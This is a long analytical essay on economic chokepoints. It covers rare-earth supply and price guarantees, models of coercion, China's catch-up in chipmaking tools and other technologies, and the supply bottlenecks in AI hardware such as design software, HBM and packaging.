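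Governments now protect MP Materials and Lynas against low prices. The US Defense Department has guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for NdPr for ten years, twice the average market price in 2024. In March 2026 Lynas agreed to a similar minimum price for 5,000 tonnes of NdPr a year for Japan.

These projects still cover only a small part of the need. According to the IEA, existing plants outside China and Myanmar produce enough to meet 45% of demand outside those two countries at the mining stage, 20% at refining and 14% for magnets. If the plants expand as planned, the figures for 2035 will be about 50%, 25% and less than 20%. Companies have also announced many new factories. Sanderson cites a count of up to 50,000 tonnes of yearly magnet capacity planned or under construction in the United States alone by 2030, while the country imports about 3,000 tonnes of magnets a year.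 Many of these factories may never open, especially if they can't get affordable heavy rare earths.

### Is know-how or price the stronger barrier?

Foreign firms have long known how to separate rare earths. Mountain Pass was a leading world supplier before China took over, and a plant at La Rochelle in France, now owned by the Belgian company Solvay, has separated them for decades. Japan is even stronger evidence that knowledge isn't enough. A Japanese company was one of the inventors of the neodymium magnet in the 1980s, and Japanese firms still make some of the best. Yet their share of sintered magnets fell from nearly half in 2005 to about 5% in 2024, as Chinese factories grew much faster and sold more cheaply.

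Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told Keen and Georges that refined rare-earth compounds from China are five to six times cheaper than those made in the West. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025* (2025) finds that mines and refineries for important minerals also typically cost 50% more to build outside the dominant producer.

Know-how matters more for heavy rare earths and for the steps after separation. Sanderson lists only one proven large-scale producer outside China of both light and heavy magnet metals and alloys, Less Common Metals in Britain. The IEA reports a shortage of skilled workers in every country except China, and waits of up to several years for some equipment. China restricts exports of this technology, and probably wouldn't if it thought rivals could easily manage without it.

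Price still seems to be a stronger barrier than know-how. It explains why so few firms outside China built plants, which led to much of the shortage of skills and equipment. Know-how mainly affects how long a target would take to recover from a cutoff, because new plants need trained staff and working machines no matter how much money a government offers.

The market is small enough that governments could afford to remove the price barrier. At the average 2025 price of $69 a kilogram, a guaranteed price of $110 would cost them $41 a kilogram. Countries outside China use about 40,000 tonnes of the magnet elements a year, equal to roughly 47,000 tonnes of oxide. If all of that were NdPr, the guarantee would cost about $1.9 billion a year. It would have cost nothing for a time in February 2026, when the market price rose above $110, but it would cost more if China raised its quotas and pushed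 prices down again. Governments would have to keep paying through years when Chinese supplies were cheap and plentiful, and after 2011 only Japan did so on a large scale.

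## Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, buyers learned to use less of them and Japan helped to finance an Australian producer. A supplier that withholds a good gives its target a reason to invest in substitutes. It also removes the foreign competition that had kept the target's own producers small. Continuing to sell funds the supplier's research, but it also helps the target's factories grow and lets its engineers learn from what they buy.

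### Why targets prepare before anyone threatens them

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the problem as a game with two moves. Governments first decide how far to subsidise home-made alternatives or restrict the use of foreign inputs. A hegemon, a country that controls inputs others need, then threatens to withhold those inputs unless the others pay or make political concessions. It can demand no more than they would lose by going without the inputs, so that loss measures its power.

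Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year using a foreign payment system and would produce $70 billion without it. The hegemon can demand up to $30 billion a year. If the country builds a home system that would let it produce $85 billion after a cutoff, the most the hegemon can demand falls to $15 billion. The home system is worth having if it costs less than $15 billion a year, even if it is worse than the foreign one and never carries a payment.

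Economies of scale make the hegemon stronger, because a domestic payment system with few users is a poor alternative to the hegemon's. In the basic version of the model, countries protect themselves by leaving the hegemon's system altogether, and all of them end up worse off than in a world without coercion. The hegemon can prevent this by committing to demand less, for instance through an international organisation. Other countries then keep using its system, and it has more power than it would without the commitment.

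The complete break depends on simplifying assumptions, including that the other countries are alike and know the hegemon will take as much as it can. Real governments have to guess whether the holder of a chokepoint will use it, and they learn a lot from the first cutoff. A promise of restraint is also hard to believe if the next government can withdraw it.

### The last suppliers matter most

Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon's power grows disproportionately as it approaches full control of an input. In their example, a hegemon controls 95% rather than 85%, and that 10% difference would have been a workable alternative for a medium-sized economy.

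A standard formula from trade economics shows how large the difference is. It uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. At an elasticity of 3, a supplier that raises its price by 1% relative to the others sells about 3% less relative to them. If buyers lose the suppliers that received a share s of their spending, the input's effective price, meaning the cost of getting the same use out of what remains, is multiplied by

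(1 − s)^(−1 ÷ (elasticity − 1))

| Share of supply lost | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 3 | Elasticity of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 85% | 6.7 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |

At an elasticity of 3, a target that depends on the holder for 99% of an input faces a tenfold price rise if the holder cuts it off. If the target can get a tenth of its needs elsewhere, the price rises only 3.2-fold, even though the target is still far from catching up. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without charging more, which is rarely true in the first months after a cutoff.

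By the same arithmetic, a holder should be cautious, because it can lose much of its power if it provokes a little diversification. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power depends heavily on financial services, where the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of what a country uses, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing.

### How rare-earth users adapted after 2010

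The rare-earth restrictions can be used to test whether scarcity leads to invention. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) worked out how much of each element every American manufacturing industry needs, directly and through its suppliers, and how hard each element is to replace. They compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones around the world, before and after 2010. To measure invention, they used a language model to find patents that improved the use of rare earths and match them to industries. NDTV's *Harvard study says China's rare earth restrictions drive innovation abroad* reports a sample of nearly 30,000 patents.

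Rare-earth prices outside China rose 10- to 45-fold, and patents there for using the elements more efficiently or doing without them surged, outpacing overall patenting in the same industries. Exports grew faster too. An industry one standard deviation more sensitive to rare earths than average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year in 2010–2018 compared with 2002–2009, or nearly 3% over eight years. The effect was largest in Europe and Japan and did not appear in China, where rare earths stayed plentiful. A worldwide boom in products that use rare earths is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would probably have lifted Chinese exports as well.

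Alfaro and colleagues also built a trade model in which this innovation cancels almost all of the harm to other countries. When technology is held fixed in the model, China gains a lot and the other countries lose considerably.

Yet China kept its leverage, as its 2025 controls showed. The inventions reduced the amount of rare earths a product needed but did not create a second large supplier.

### What American suppliers lost

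*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured what US export controls cost American firms. The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that American firms need a licence to supply with certain goods. The paper compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to these lists with similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry.

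The share prices of 156 affected suppliers fell about 2.5% further than market movements would predict, measured from ten days before each announcement to twenty days after it. This was a one-time loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total.

The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods. Within three years, the suppliers had found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. This is some evidence against the fear that controls leave the chokepoint's holder with too little to invest, although capital spending does not measure research.

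The listed Chinese firms formed new ties with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. When one country withholds a good that others also sell, those other sellers may gain before the target has built a substitute.

### Chinese chipmaking tools as the current test

Chipmaking equipment other than lithography is a good case for studying induced substitution, because China already had toolmakers when the United States imposed broad controls in October 2022. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the domestic share of China's equipment market at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025. The table gives Yole Group's estimates by process step.

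| Tools | What they do | Domestic share in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Add thin films to the wafer | Over 30% |
| Etching and cleaning | Remove material and residue | Over 30% |
| Polishing and thinning | Make the wafer flat or thinner | Over 30% |
| Ion implantation | Fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts | About 12% |
| Measurement and inspection | Find errors and defects | About 12% |

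Chinese toolmakers have less success abroad. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts their share of world sales at 12.6% in polishing tools, 10.2% in etching and cleaning, 9.8% in deposition, and 0.2% in lithography.

Other estimates of the domestic share go up to 35%, partly because they count different things. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports a Chinese research firm's estimate that domestic tools account for about 23% of the money spent on new tools and 35% of tools installed. If both figures describe the same tools, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Part of that gap would be because China still imports lithography machines, which are among the most expensive tools.

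Forecasts differ more. The broker Bernstein estimated the domestic share at 16% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, according to CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*. In October 2026 the Vietnamese news site Soha reported that Bernstein expected 28% for 2026 and 52% by 2028. Yole Group expects only 39% by 2030. Bernstein's 2028 forecast looks optimistic, even though Beijing has ways to speed up the shift. That would require gains of 12 points a year after 2026, compared with five in 2025 and an expected seven in 2026. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn* reports that new production lines must use at least 50% domestic equipment and that chipmakers can get subsidies of up to 15% for buying it.

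With an elasticity of 3, the price formula suggests that losing all foreign tools would have multiplied the effective price of equipment by 3.5 in 2021 and, after these gains, by 2.1 in 2025. But a factory can't make up for a missing lithography machine by buying more etchers, so the formula works better for one step at a time. The steps where China has almost no alternative still limit what its factories can do. These shares also cover equipment for all generations of chips, so they may hide greater dependence at the frontier. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the memory maker YMTC wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese but still needs foreign ones for its advanced chips.

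The protected market has also produced a price war. The toolmaker Naura had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020, but its gross margin fell to 41.4%. In the first half of 2026, nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1%, but most margins did not improve, according to Hsiao's *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* describes dozens of firms selling much the same products. Lower margins leave each firm less money for research, though mergers could ease this.

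### Did the controls change China's aim or only its speed?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls of 2022. Made in China 2025, an industrial programme launched in 2015, set targets for it. On this view, the controls can't have caused the campaign, which was already seven years old.

But the Chinese government's aim did not determine what Chinese chipmakers bought. Six years into the programme, domestic toolmakers still had only 8% of their home market. USCC's *Made in China 2025* found that China tended to miss its goals where a few strong foreign firms dominated and newcomers needed heavy investment and closely held know-how, and it lists integrated circuits among the industries with mixed results. After 2022, a Chinese chipmaker that relied on American tools could no longer be sure of getting more, so it had a reason to let domestic toolmakers practise on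 its production lines, much as Korean chipmakers did after Japan's licensing change. China's world share in polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, according to an earlier CSET analysis.

The timing does not fit every tool, since Chinese firms lost world market share in ion implantation over the five years to 2024 and gained only in 2025. Subsidies and a worldwide shortage of equipment also helped domestic makers, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Most likely, the controls sped up China's effort to replace foreign equipment much more than they changed its aim. The faster pace still reduces the holder's leverage, which depends largely on how long the target needs to replace a supply.

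### Threats, slow licences and bans

A chokepoint holder that only threatens a cutoff keeps its sales, but the target can start preparing as soon as it takes the threat seriously. Chinese chipmakers have been stockpiling foreign lithography machines while Congress debates the MATCH Act.

Slow licensing can cause as much substitution as a ban. Licensing delays in 2019 led South Korean firms to replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride, although Japan never banned its sale to them. China's 2025 licences probably protected its position better. Foreign carmakers could soon buy finished Chinese magnets again, so they had less reason to pay for new suppliers, while rival magnet makers still lacked dysprosium.

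The United States restricts China's access to tools for making advanced chips but allows the sale of many others. Its three largest toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, still earned about $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. These sales finance American research and take business from Chinese rivals, but they also equip Chinese factories. Beijing can end them by telling its chipmakers to buy domestic tools, so selling can preserve American leverage only while Beijing lets its firms buy. In AI chips, Bernstein expected Chinese mandates and American controls together to cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 66% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

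A complete ban gives the target the strongest reason to invest in a substitute. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told CNA that forcing ASML to withdraw its engineers would give Chinese immersion lithography "a huge shot in the arm". But progress can still be slow even with a strong motive, as China has had no access to EUV machines since 2019 and has only a prototype. A complete ban therefore weakens the supplier's leverage least where the target is far from a working substitute. In etching or deposition, Chinese firms already supply about 30% of the market, and a ban would give them most of the rest.

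The holder's leverage may also run out unused. Suppose a target would need twelve years to replace a supply at its normal pace, and a ban would make it work 1.5 times as fast. A ban today would hurt for eight years. If the holder waits six years, the target will have done half the work, and a ban would hurt for only four. By waiting, the holder gives up four years of harm to the target but gets six more years of sales and chances to bargain. A government that wants concessions may prefer to wait, while one that mainly wants to slow the target down has reason to act early.

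## Which features predict that a chokepoint survives determined catch-up?

Jet engines and EUV machines suggest that a chokepoint lasts where followers need tacit knowledge and years of testing. People study these two because control over them lasted, so they can't show on their own whether those features matter. A technology whose leaders lost control may have needed just as much tacit knowledge.

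### Four leads that did not last

The solar and rail figures in the table come from USCC and the battery figure from Rhodium Group. The LCD shares are approximate.

| Technology | Early leaders | What followers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | American, Japanese and German firms | China had 47% of world solar manufacturing in 2015 and at least 80% of every stage by 2025 |
| LCD panels | Japanese firms, with over 90% of the market in the mid-1990s | Korean firms passed them by about 2001, and Chinese firms had over half the market by the early 2020s |
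| High-speed trains | Japanese, French, German and Canadian firms | China's network grew from 417 miles in 2008 to 27,984 in 2023, and its state trainmaker now competes with the firms that taught it |
| Electric-car batteries | Japanese and Korean firms | Chinese firms had about 85% of world capacity for battery cells by about 2024 |

Chinese solar makers bought production equipment abroad and at first sold most of their output to Europe, where governments subsidised solar power. The USCC credits their later dominance to state loans, control of the whole supply chain and improvements on the factory floor. In LCDs, Korean firms kept building larger factories through downturns while Japanese firms held back. The Chinese firm BOE bought a Korean LCD business in 2003, and Samsung stopped making LCD panels in 2022.

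China required foreign trainmakers to form joint ventures and hand over key technology to take part in its rail-building programme. A firm that refused would have left the orders to its rivals. China also used demand from its own car buyers to favour domestic battery production. From 2015 to 2019, electric cars qualified for Chinese subsidies only with Chinese-made batteries, and the government's list of recommended suppliers left out Samsung, LG and Panasonic.

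None of the leaders' governments seriously tried to keep the technology from the follower in these cases. The four cases are therefore good evidence of how fast a lead can fade when firms sell equipment and know-how, but weaker evidence of what happens when a government forbids the sale. China also couldn't strike the same bargain over advanced chips as it did over trains. Its exporters needed foreign chips, so its officials, according to the USCC, were unwilling to close the market to companies that kept their technology at home.

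### The 35 dependencies of 2018

In 2018, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran a series on 35 "stranglehold" technologies, ranging from lithography machines to underwater connectors. CSET's *35 key stranglehold technologies*, a translation of an official summary, describes them as things China must import because it can't make them well enough or can't make enough of them.

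This is a better sample than a handful of famous cases because the journalists could not know in 2018 which dependencies would last. But it isn't neutral. It leaves out dependencies that China had already ended, such as solar cells. The newspaper's editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, also used the series to argue that Chinese science was much further behind than propaganda suggested, according to China Policy's *Don't believe the hype*.

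Published counts of how many of the 35 chokepoints China has overcome cluster around 60%, but they are weak evidence. About five years after the series, DiskMFR's *China's 35 Critical Technologies*, a company blog, counted at least 21 from public information. In *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies*, Zhang (2025) introduces a translated Chinese article by claiming that China has "broken foreign monopolies" in 60–70% of the areas, but the article gives the same percentage for "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress", a much lower standard.

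The article also overstates China's progress in one area and understates it in another. It credits SMEE with delivering immersion lithography machines, but Rhodium Group said in the same month that China did not make them. It lists chip-polishing equipment among the areas that foreign firms still dominate, although Chinese toolmakers already had about a tenth of world sales.

Ballpoint pens show why it matters whether catch-up is judged by a working sample or by what factories buy. In 2011 China's science ministry launched a project to make the tiny steel balls in pen tips, which the country imported. According to the newsletter The Asymmetric, a state steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of public money. But Chinese pen makers were reluctant to use the new tips, which didn't work well with their Swiss machines or their Japanese and German ink. China still reportedly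 imports 80% of its ballpoints.

CSET found the same pattern in the 35 articles. Chinese firms often bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and university breakthroughs often failed to reach the market. Some of these chokepoints were therefore weaker than they looked, because a buyer that only prefers the foreign product can switch when it has to. For example, American farm-machinery brands were strong in China partly because of their service networks. But Chinese-made cotton-picking machines took over the domestic market after the United States restricted dealings connected with forced labour in Xinjiang, where most Chinese cotton grows.

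China's leadership doesn't claim to have finished catching up. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" in chips, machine tools, high-tech equipment, critical software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, according to Trivium China's *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025).

### Ten years of Made in China 2025

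Made in China 2025 offers a larger sample, with over 250 targets in ten industries. Reviewers disagree about the results because they measure different things. USCC, which compares its verdict with several others, judged that China broadly met its goals in five of the ten industries. The South China Morning Post counted 86% of the targets as met, while the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China found technological leadership in only three industries and significant reliance on foreign suppliers in the other seven.

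Reviewers disagree about what China's target for chipmaking equipment was and whether China met it. USCC says the goal was half the home market by 2020 and that China missed it, with a share of 16% in late 2024. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the goal was 30% and that China beat it, with 35% in 2025.

The reviews are more useful for their explanations. USCC found that closely held know-how, trusted foreign brands and a need for basic research held China back. China did well where firms could improve a product on the factory floor. Rhodium Group found that Chinese firms gained most in industries with large home demand, heavy capital needs or no established leader. Drones and electric cars had no established leader when Chinese firms entered.

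USCC's review lists large upfront investment as a barrier to China, while Rhodium Group's lists it as an advantage for China. Both can be right if money helps only where it can buy what is missing. Chinese shipyards received about $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013 and came to lead the world in tonnage. The state has put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, but making the most advanced chips still requires machines that nobody will sell to China.

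### Does a fast-moving technology favour the follower?

The economist Keun Lee measures a technology's cycle time by the average age of the earlier patents that its patents cite. A patent from 2020 that cites others from 2018, 2014 and 2010 has an average gap of six years. Lee argues that latecomers do better in technologies with short cycles, because the leaders' old knowledge soon loses its value and a newcomer has less to master. Samsung became the largest maker of DRAM memory chips in 1992, less than ten years after it entered the business.

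*Schumpeterian Analysis of Catch-up and Post-Catchup in Korean Capitalism* reports that South Korea and Taiwan have tended to specialise in short-cycle technologies since the mid-1980s, while the main advanced countries specialise in longer-cycle ones. Lee and Lee (2021), in *Catching-up national innovations systems (NIS) in China and post-catching-up NIS in Korea*, find that China now specialises in the same way that South Korea and Taiwan did earlier. These patterns show which technologies successful latecomers worked in, but they are only indirect evidence that short cycles caused their success. Lee (2014), in *Hypothesizing a theory of technological turning points*, considers whether cycle time alone can explain a process as complex as catch-up.

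Others, by contrast, expect a fast-moving frontier to protect the leader. USCC says newcomers in advanced chipmaking struggle to match the pace of the leading firms. Suppose a follower is five generations behind and needs 18 months to master each one. If the leader brings out a new generation every two years, the follower gains a sixth of a generation a year and takes 30 years to catch up. If the leader slows to one every five years, the follower catches up in less than 11 years.

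That arithmetic assumes the follower has to work through every generation, which isn't true if a new generation makes the old skills useless. In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished changes that destroy the leaders' competence from changes that build on it. Electric cars made a century of experience with petrol engines much less valuable, so Chinese carmakers could start almost level with established ones. EUV machines replaced lenses with mirrors but still needed ASML's wafer stages and Zeiss's polishing skills. Short cycles probably help followers when changes destroy the leaders' competence and help leaders when changes build on it, so cycle time alone is a poor guide to whether a chokepoint will last.

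### Complex products made in small numbers

Mike Hobday, Andrew Davies and Andrea Prencipe study complex product systems, which are expensive, customised products made singly or in small batches, such as flight simulators and aircraft engines. A newcomer has few units to learn from. Its customers often help design the product, so it needs their trust before it has a track record. Prencipe found that engine makers keep up their knowledge of the control systems they buy because they have to fit each new version into the engine. Davies has described how makers of complex products move into running and maintaining them, which ties the customer more closely to the supplier.

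Product complexity seems to have slowed catch-up in Chinese shipbuilding without stopping it. In 2024 Chinese yards delivered 53% of the world's ships by tonnage, up from 5% in 1999, and won 75% of new orders for oil tankers and bulk carriers. They delivered only about 20% of liquefied natural gas tankers, which are more complex and have to keep their cargo below minus 160 °C, but they won 38% of new orders for them.

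High-speed trains are harder for the theory to explain. A train contains thousands of parts from many suppliers, and few countries buy many trains, yet China mastered the technology in about a decade. It built so much track that a product normally made in small batches became a mass product at home. Chinese trainmakers have progressed more slowly abroad, where they still have to win over one railway at a time. Overseas sales made up 16% of Chinese train sales between 2020 and 2023, against a target of 40% by 2025.

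### Eight factors that could protect a chokepoint

Testing these ideas against each other requires defining the factors in ways that don't depend on the outcome. It would be circular, for example, to call a technology highly tacit because followers took thirty years to learn it. In the table, a higher score means the factor should favour the holder.

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
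| Tacit content | Bought machines and instructions are nearly enough | The maker also needs some experienced staff | It needs experienced teams in several firms |
| Interdependent subsystems | One material or process | A handful | Dozens |
| Qualification, from working sample to routine purchase | Under a year | One to three years | Over three years |
| Dependence on service | None | Other firms can do most of it | Only the maker can supply what it needs |
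| Holders, counted as governments that would all have to refuse | Five or more | Two to four | One |
| Target's home market | Large, and the state steers orders to home producers | Large, but buyers choose freely | Small |
| Can more units of a worse product do the job? | Yes | Partly, or at a higher cost | No |
| Can the finished product be copied? | Owning one is enough to make more | Taking it apart reveals the design but not the process | It reveals almost nothing |

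The next table uses these definitions to score eleven cases. The first five are leads that still held in late 2026. The other six are leads that followers overcame, scored as they stood when catch-up began. All the scores are rough judgements, and another person could reasonably change many of them by a point.

| Case | Tacit | Subsystems | Qualification | Service | Holders | Market | Worse product | Copying | Total |
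|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held:** airliner engines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| EUV machines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Most accurate machine tools | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| EUV photoresist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Heavy rare earths | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| **Lost:** fighter engines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
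| High-speed trains | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| LCD panels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Electric-car batteries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Solar cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Qualification time separates the two groups best, averaging 1.4 points where suppliers kept control and 0.7 where they lost it. Dependence on service comes next (1.0 against 0.3), followed by whether the job rules out a worse product (1.4 against 0.8). A solar farm can make up for poor panels by installing more of them, but an airline can't make up for unreliable engines that way. Tacit content differs less than one might expect, because several of the technologies whose suppliers lost control also needed experienced people, and the followers hired them or learned from partners.

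The number of subsystems averages 1.0 in both groups, which counts against the simplest version of the complex-products argument. The two complex products that China mastered, fighter engines and high-speed trains, both had the state as a patient customer. Makers of airliner engines have to sell to airlines that can buy better ones. EUV machines don't fit this pattern yet, since the Chinese state is willing to steer orders to a domestic machine but nobody has one ready to sell.

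The number of holders also doesn't predict whether a chokepoint survives. Japanese firms alone made nearly all LCD panels and still lost their lead, while the lead in precision machine tools has lasted even though dozens of firms share it. Having few holders makes a technology easier to withhold, but it doesn't make the technology harder to learn.

These cases can't properly test whether it matters how hard a product is to copy, because none of them scores zero on that factor. Owning a jet engine or a battery, for example, is never enough to make another. The eight factors also don't explain rare earths well, because China's low prices did more to keep rivals out than any technical difficulty did.

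### How easily luck could produce this result

A qualification time of at least a year appears in all five cases where suppliers kept control and in three of the six where they didn't, so it correctly predicts eight of the eleven outcomes. If the five "held" results were assigned at random, they would all fall among the eight cases with long qualification times in 56 of 462 possible arrangements, or 12% of the time. If eight factors with no predictive value each had that 12% chance, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 64%. Anyone scoring the cases also knows how they ended, which could bias the scoring.

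The cases aren't independent either. China is the follower in most of them, so the results may reflect its strengths, such as a huge home market and a state that tolerates years of financial losses. A smaller country might fail to catch up in batteries as well as engines. The leading suppliers' willingness to sell know-how could also explain why several chokepoints were lost, even if the eight factors played no part.

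Which technologies count as "held" or "lost" also depends on the date. A table drawn up in 2010 would have listed fighter engines as "held." Japanese firms lost their lead in LCD panels within about six years of holding over 90% of the market, and chipmakers have used EUV machines in commercial production only since 2019.

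## Which parts of AI hardware are chokepoints of the same kind?

Engineers design an AI processor in specialised software. A factory prints the design onto silicon to make logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. A packaging plant then mounts the dies beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Data centres link thousands of the finished processors. American companies design nearly all the best processors, but they rely on Taiwan for logic dies and mostly on South Korea for HBM.

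Processors differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading, so analysts convert the counts into H100-equivalents, named after a processor Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip that does arithmetic half as fast as an H100 counts as half an H100.

### Design software and the logic die

Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, made about three-quarters of world sales of chip design software in 2024. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA belongs to Germany's Siemens but does much of its work in the United States. The software places and wires billions of transistors and checks the design before the chip is manufactured. It has to model each factory's process accurately, so its developers work with chipmakers for years before a new process is ready.

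A customer who loses access can keep running an old copy, but that copy has no models for newer manufacturing processes. The US government told the three firms in May 2025 to stop unlicensed sales to China, and lifted the order in July as part of a deal in which China resumed approving rare earth exports. The software clearly had some bargaining value, though the US was offering other things too.

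TSMC makes the logic chips for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's rivals. It took around 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and a larger share in the most advanced processes. EUV machines and huge budgets are not enough to catch up with TSMC. Samsung and Intel have both, but they have struggled to match its yields and win its customers.

China's SMIC has to make chips without EUV. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) puts the density of SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin processors. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead until 2030.

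SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but large dies are harder to make because each has more room for a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, and each covers 137 square millimetres. With the same density of defects, the yield is

Yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

That gives 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres and 12% for one of 800, which is close to the largest a scanner can print. Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. This probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 model to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950.

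Even with poor yields, SMIC seems to have enough wafer capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at a conservative 60,000 wafers a month, and estimated that Ascend dies would need at most 20,000.

### Memory is the tighter limit

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They thin memory dies, stack eight or more of them and connect the layers with thousands of vertical wires, so one bad joint can ruin a stack. Samsung, one of the world's largest memory makers, needed about a year and a half to win Nvidia's approval for one recent generation of HBM.

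Part of the scarcity is temporary, because demand has grown faster than factory capacity. The three makers plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030. China's shortage comes instead from American rules that have kept foreign HBM out since the end of 2024. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks just before the rules took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the memory in this year's Ascend processors. The smuggling figures are speculative.

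| Memory | Ascend processors, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The American and Korean hold on HBM is strong now but weakening fast. Only 16% of the processors use Chinese HBM, and most of that comes from CXMT, whose HBM is about two generations behind the best. But CXMT already makes ordinary memory in volume, and SemiAnalysis expects it to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. On those figures, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's usable HBM supply is 73 times what Chinese makers can provide to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times in 2028.

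### Packaging is a weaker chokepoint

TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging for AI processors. Its customers have had to wait, mostly because it couldn't add capacity fast enough. China is relatively strong in packaging. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and most of the tools for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies copper to copper, are outside American controls. The Dutch firm Besi, which makes some of these tools, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the last quarter.

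Huawei hopes to compensate for its lack of EUV with packaging that stacks layers of logic, fitting more transistors on the same footprint. It plans to use stacked logic in phone chips first and in an Ascend processor only in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans stacked logic for 2028, on a much denser process.

### Processors and the software that runs them

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI processors in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei will produce about 1.5 million, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Other Chinese designers add to this supply, and Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon is targeting 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but they compete with Huawei for the same wafers and memory.

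Nvidia also has American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google processors equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei is likely to make all year. An American buyer can therefore do without Nvidia, at some cost. US export controls also restrict Google's chips, so Chinese buyers can't legally use them as a way around the controls.

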